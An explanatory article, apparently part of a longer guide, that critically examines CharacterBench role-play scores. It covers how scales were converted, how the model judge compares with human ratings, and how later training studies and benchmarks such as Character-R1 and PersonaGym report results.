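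General-purpose models scored as well as or better than models built for role-play. In Chinese, Claude 3 Opus averaged 3.82, Qwen2-72B 3.80 and Llama 3 70B 3.79. Baichuan-NPC, the best of the role-play models, averaged 3.65, and the other four scored between 3.21 and 3.54. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because only the general-purpose models had to keep their replies within 15 words. Baichuan-NPC also had the highest knowledge score of any model, so it might have been the right choice for a developer who needs a historical character.

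The overall average also depends on how the aspects are weighted. It is the mean of 13 scores. Four of them measure attribute and behaviour consistency, which each have two forms, and only one measures memory. If all six aspects counted equally, Qwen2-72B would overtake Claude 3 Opus, at 3.80 against 3.79.

### Fitting several scales onto one

The human raters used two grades for morality, five for human-likeness and engagement, and three or four for everything else. Zhou and colleagues state only that they normalised the scores to a 5-point scale, and the instructions that Zhou and colleagues published with their code don't cover this step. There are two obvious ways to do it. If *g* is the average grade and *m* is the highest grade on the scale, the formulas are:

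divided score = 5 × *g* / *m*

stretched score = 1 + 4 × (*g* − 1) / (*m* − 1)

Division turns the lower of the two morality grades into 2.5, while stretching turns it into 1.

The published scores suggest that the researchers used division rather than stretching. Each model wrote 250 replies per dimension, so one more safe reply would raise a stretched morality score by 4/250, or 0.016. After rounding, a stretched score could be 4.82 or 4.84 but not 4.83, and 4.87 or 4.89 but not 4.88. Yet GLM-4 scored 4.83 for morality stability and Claude 3 Opus scored 4.88, so the researchers can't have used stretching unless some replies were missing. Both scores are possible with division, because each safe reply adds exactly 0.01.

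Later scores are also consistent with division. *Character-R1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of training for role-play, gives CharacterBench scores to three decimal places. If each model wrote 200 replies per dimension, division would produce steps of 0.00625 on a 4-point scale. Twelve of the 14 such scores for the study's two untrained models fall on one of these steps.

Rescaling by division favours scales with fewer grades. Suppose a model's replies as Hester averaged halfway between the lowest and highest grades on every dimension. The scores would be 3.75 for morality, 3.33 on the 3-point scales, 3.13 on the 4-point scales and 3.00 for human-likeness. The model would appear to do better on morality than on human-likeness, even though its average was halfway up both scales.

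### One model under three methods

GLM-4 scored 4.83 for morality stability. Undoing the rescaling gives an average grade of 4.83 × 2/5 = 1.932. The only grades are 1 and 2, so CharacterJudge must have passed 93% of the replies with a grade of 2. Converting grade 1 to a score of 1 and grade 2 to a score of 5 would instead give an average of 1 + 4 × 0.932 = 4.73.

The table compares the published aspect scores with stretched ones. The last column instead uses the larger set of replies that people graded, and counts every reply that got more than the lowest grade.

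| Aspect | Published | Stretched | Above the lowest grade, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 4.83 | 4.73 | 85% |
| Memory | 3.81 | 3.73 | 76% |
| Attributes and behaviour | 3.80 | 3.66 | 84% |
| Believability | 3.35 | 3.35 | 94% |
| Knowledge | 3.25 | 3.05 | 59% |
| Emotion | 3.19 | 3.07 | 91% |

After stretching, morality still scores far higher than the other dimensions, and the only change in order is that knowledge and emotion, whose scores were nearly equal, swap places. So division inflates the morality score, but it isn't the main reason morality comes first.

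The last column changes much more, with believability and emotion moving to the top and morality falling to third. This shows that morality's lead depends on where the rubric sets the boundaries between grades. If raters had to choose only between "incoherent" and "coherent", nearly every model would score very high on human-likeness. The change doesn't prove that GLM-4 was better at emotion than at morality, because the lowest grades mean different things. A reply gets the lowest grade for morality if it approves of a crime, but for human-likeness only if it is ungrammatical or incoherent.

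Knowledge comes last or nearly last under all three methods, so we can be more confident that it is a weakness. Converting the scores also doesn't change how the models rank on any one dimension, since all the models were graded on the same scale. For example, GLM-4 beats Claude 3 Opus on human-likeness in Chinese, 3.29 to 2.95, and stays ahead under every formula.

The last column also casts doubt on the 93%. People passed only 85% of GLM-4's replies on the two moral dimensions. For the seven models that people graded, CharacterJudge's scores imply that about 9% of replies were unsafe, while people found 15%. The replies were different but the questions were of the same kind, so the judge is probably too lenient on morality. Voting may add to the problem. If the judge is slightly more likely to rate a doubtful reply "safe", most of its ten votes will usually be "safe", and the final result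 won't show the doubt.

Small gaps between models may be due to chance. With 250 replies, GLM-4's score of 4.83 is uncertain by about 0.08 either way, even if the judge makes no mistakes. A morality score of 4.85 against a rival's 4.80 is therefore not a good reason for a developer to choose a model for Hester.

### Do people rank the models the same way?

To check the benchmark against human opinion, Zhou and colleagues gave ten annotators two characters each. The annotators talked with ten models in Chinese for at least 20 turns and gave each model an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers ranked the models by their total scores and compared this ranking with the rankings from three benchmarks. A negative rank correlation means models ranked higher in one list tend to rank lower in the other.

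| Benchmark | All characters | Fictional characters | Other characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CharacterBench | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| SocialBench | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| CharacterEval | 0.21 | 0.19 | −0.34 |

The study's second measure, Kendall's correlation, is easier to picture because it compares rankings pair by pair. Ten models make 45 pairs. If there are no ties, CharacterBench orders about 36 of them the same way the annotators do, compared with roughly 31 for SocialBench and 26 for CharacterEval. Random guessing would match the annotators on 22.5 pairs on average.

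Ten models are too few for precise claims. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.73 from ten models is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.9. CharacterBench probably agrees with people to some extent, but the evidence that it agrees better than SocialBench is weaker than it looks from the two figures. The correlation of 0.53 for non-fictional characters, such as celebrities and people from daily life, could be due to chance, and many companion apps and simulated patients need characters of this kind.

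The choice of models made the test harder. The ten didn't include the four models with the lowest Chinese averages, so the averages of those tested ranged only from 3.52 to 3.82. Including those four would probably have produced a higher correlation, because almost any benchmark scores a very bad model below a good one.

The check also applies only to the overall ranking. The annotators didn't score memory, emotion or morality separately, so their agreement can't validate an emotion score of 3.2 or a memory score of 3.8.

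### Role-aware reasoning

Later researchers have used CharacterBench to measure whether a new training method works. Their results help to explain what the scores respond to.

In *Thinking in Character*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before they reply. This can harm role-play, they say, because the model may concentrate on the problem and forget the character, or may reason in a formal style that doesn't suit the character. Their remedy, role-aware reasoning, trains a small model in two stages.

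1. **Keeping the character in mind.** A large reasoning model receives instructions about the character's emotions, experiences, standpoint and motives, then writes thoughts and replies as that character. The small model learns to imitate them.
2. **Matching the style to the scene.** The large model writes both suitable and unsuitable thoughts for each scene. The small model learns to prefer factual thoughts in a scene that calls for logic, and thoughts drawn from the character's own knowledge in a lively one.

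Hester might reason factually about when the tide will let a boat leave, and more vividly when Daniel's boat is late.

The researchers trained versions of Llama 3 8B. These are some of the CharacterBench scores:

| Version | Memory | Attributes (model-written question) | Morality stability | Human-likeness | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play dialogue | 3.28 | 3.64 | 4.37 | 2.56 | 3.19 |
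| Trained on ordinary reasoning | 3.81 | 4.14 | 4.78 | 2.68 | 3.57 |
| The same, forced to reason for longer | 2.59 | 2.58 | 4.96 | 2.14 | 3.05 |
| Role-aware reasoning | 3.99 | 4.23 | 4.82 | 2.78 | 3.69 |

The third row is the most useful for reading scores. The researchers made the model reason for longer by replacing the signal to stop with words such as "wait". Its morality stability rose to 4.96, meaning the judge passed 98% of its replies. Its memory score fell to 2.59, an average grade of about 2.1 out of 4, where grade 2 is for a reply that doesn't answer the question. A rambling reply that misses the user's question can still be inoffensive, so a model can score well on morality while failing to play its character.

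Removing the first stage of role-aware reasoning had a similar effect. Engagement fell from 2.93 to 2.22, while morality stability rose from 4.82 to 4.90.

The average rose from 3.19 to 3.69, but the starting point was low. Zhou and colleagues had given the ordinary chat version of Llama 3 8B an average of 3.65 in English. Training on role-play dialogue may have produced a worse role-player than that chat model, and role-aware reasoning may mostly have made up the loss. This comparison is rough because the two studies didn't use identical settings. But in *Character-R1*, Tang and colleagues applied role-aware reasoning to two models that already had chat training, and the averages rose by only 0.01 and 0.02.

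### Scores from 2026

The method in *Character-R1* rewards a model for identifying, before it replies, which features of the character matter, such as worldview or style, and for describing them correctly. It also rewards replies that share wording with a reference answer. Qwen2.5-7B's average score rose from 3.73 to 3.83, but the gains were uneven.

| Dimension | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Memory consistency | 3.94 | 4.44 |
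| Fact accuracy | 2.36 | 2.69 |
| Emotional self-regulation | 3.24 | 3.46 |
| Morality stability | 4.92 | 4.93 |
| Empathetic responsiveness | 3.10 | 3.07 |
| Human-likeness | 3.12 | 3.03 |

An average would hide that this model's memory improved but its human-likeness did not. The 650 training samples also came from CharacterBench, so the model may have learned to handle the benchmark's style of question. An evaluator would want to see the same improvement in memory on questions from other sources.

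Training for role-play can also lower scores. *AdaMARP* (2026), which presents a multi-character role-play system, reports that training Qwen2.5-7B on existing role-play datasets, including CoSER, generally lowered its CharacterBench results. However, *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* reports that a CoSER-trained Qwen2.5-7B scored 49.0 out of 100 on CoSER's own benchmark, against 41.3 for the ordinary version and 45.9 for GPT-5-Chat. A model does well on a test that resembles its training data, so the general models' lead on CharacterBench doesn't show that specialised training fails everywhere.

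The same study gives newer CharacterBench scores. GPT-5-Chat, a model from 2025, had the same uneven pattern as the models of 2024:

| Aspect | GPT-5-Chat | Claude 3 Opus, Chinese | Claude 3 Opus, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 4.91 | 4.83 | 4.79 |
| Attributes and behaviour | 4.21 | 4.10 | 4.12 |
| Believability | 3.63 | 3.15 | 3.33 |
| Memory | 3.52 | 3.98 | 4.01 |
| Knowledge | 3.22 | 3.39 | 3.48 |
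| Emotion | 3.21 | 3.30 | 3.39 |
| Average of all 13 | 3.87 | 3.82 | 3.88 |

Doubao-1.5-Pro-Character, a specialised model, averaged 3.84, so the gap between general and specialised models was very small here.

Scores from separate studies are poor evidence of progress over time. By these numbers, role-play barely improved between early 2024 and GPT-5-Chat, and memory got worse, which is hard to believe because GPT-5-Chat handles long conversations far better than its predecessors. CharacterJudge was trained to grade using replies from seven early-2024 models, so it may misjudge newer writing styles. The prompts may also have differed, and a reply that stays in character but gives only half the answer loses marks for memory. A better way to measure progress is to run the old and new models together with the same prompt and have people check a sample of the grades.

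### Why the scores are uneven

One explanation is that developers work hard to make models safe and may care less whether a persona sounds right. The Llama results offer some support, because they clearly show that safety depends on training. As scored by CharacterJudge, the version trained on role-play dialogue gave acceptable replies to 75% of toxic messages, compared with 92% for the ordinary chat version. But the role-play version also scored lower on every other dimension, so the results don't show that developers favour safety over the rest.

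The tests may also differ in difficulty. A model can pass a moral test just by declining to answer. PersonaGym scores every task from 1 to 5, so gaps between its tasks can't come from converting scales. Shi and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B scored 4.91 on toxicity control but only 3.13 to 3.75 on the other four tasks. After further training, those four scores rose by 0.50 to 0.62, while toxicity control rose by only 0.01. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, scored 4.88 on toxicity control. These toxicity scores were all too close to the maximum to distinguish a weak role-player from a strong one.

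Difficulty explains much of the low knowledge score too. GLM-4's score of 3.25 is the average of 3.69 for boundary consistency and 2.82 for fact accuracy, and the fact questions are about a biography that the model isn't given. Language also affects fact accuracy, as three of the Chinese role-play models scored 0.43 to 0.66 points lower when asked the same questions in English.

In PersonaArena, by contrast, GPT-5.1 scored well above its 3.65 for emotional expression on knowledge accuracy, with 4.43. The personas are based on anonymised blog posts, and the model is given their details. Its high score therefore mostly reflects how it uses facts it has been given, while CharacterBench's fact accuracy score depends on facts the model must already know. The PersonaArena result is more relevant to a developer whose characters are all invented.

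Finally, the scoring may create the pattern. Shi and colleagues had six judge models score the same scenes. DeepSeek-R1 gave Phi-4's portrayals an average of 4.50, while GPT-4o gave them 3.29, a larger gap than the one between GLM-4's memory and emotion scores. The judges' rankings of the models were also less stable than Shi and colleagues say. DeepSeek-R1 gave GPT-4.1 the lowest score of the four models, and GPT-4o gave it the highest. With only three scenes per model, such reversals may be due to chance, but some judges were plainly more lenient than others.

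CharacterBench has one judge, but it was trained on a separate set of human grades for each dimension. If people graded engagement more strictly than empathy, the judge would too. This makes the low scores for emotion and believability the hardest to interpret. They may reflect a real weakness, or the criteria for a top grade may be ones that few good replies could meet. Some top grades require gestures, warmth or wit, which Hester might rightly leave out.

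The explanations can all be partly true. The developer needs a better model or more training if emotion is a real weakness, and a better rubric if the grades are too strict.

### Making scores easier to compare

Scores from people playing the same characters would help to separate these explanations. CharacterBench already includes conversations in which paid workers played characters. An evaluator could have people write replies to the test questions for those characters, mix them with the models' replies, and grade them all without showing who wrote which. These invented scores show how that might change the interpretation:

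| Dimension | Model | People | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality stability | 4.8 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| Memory consistency | 3.8 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| Engagement | 3.4 | 3.5 | 0.1 |

The model scores lowest on engagement, but people score only slightly higher, so the rubric is probably demanding. Memory is the more urgent problem despite its higher score, because the model falls further short of people there. Shortfalls on different scales aren't exactly equivalent, and paid workers can be careless, but comparing the model with people is much more informative than looking at its scores alone.

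Evaluators can also report shares of replies instead of converted scores. *TRACE Bench* does this with its checklist items, and reports short-term memory as the share of cases in which the model remembers a fact the user mentioned earlier. A developer can understand "Hester forgot the wedding in 12 of 50 conversations" without knowing how many grades the scale had.

For graded dimensions, the evaluator should publish the share of replies at each grade, because versions of a persona that behave differently can have the same average. Two versions of Hester could both average 2.5 out of 4 for memory if one gave half-right answers and evasions in equal numbers, while the other answered perfectly half the time and contradicted the conversation the other half. The first would be a vague companion, and the second would be useless as a simulated patient.
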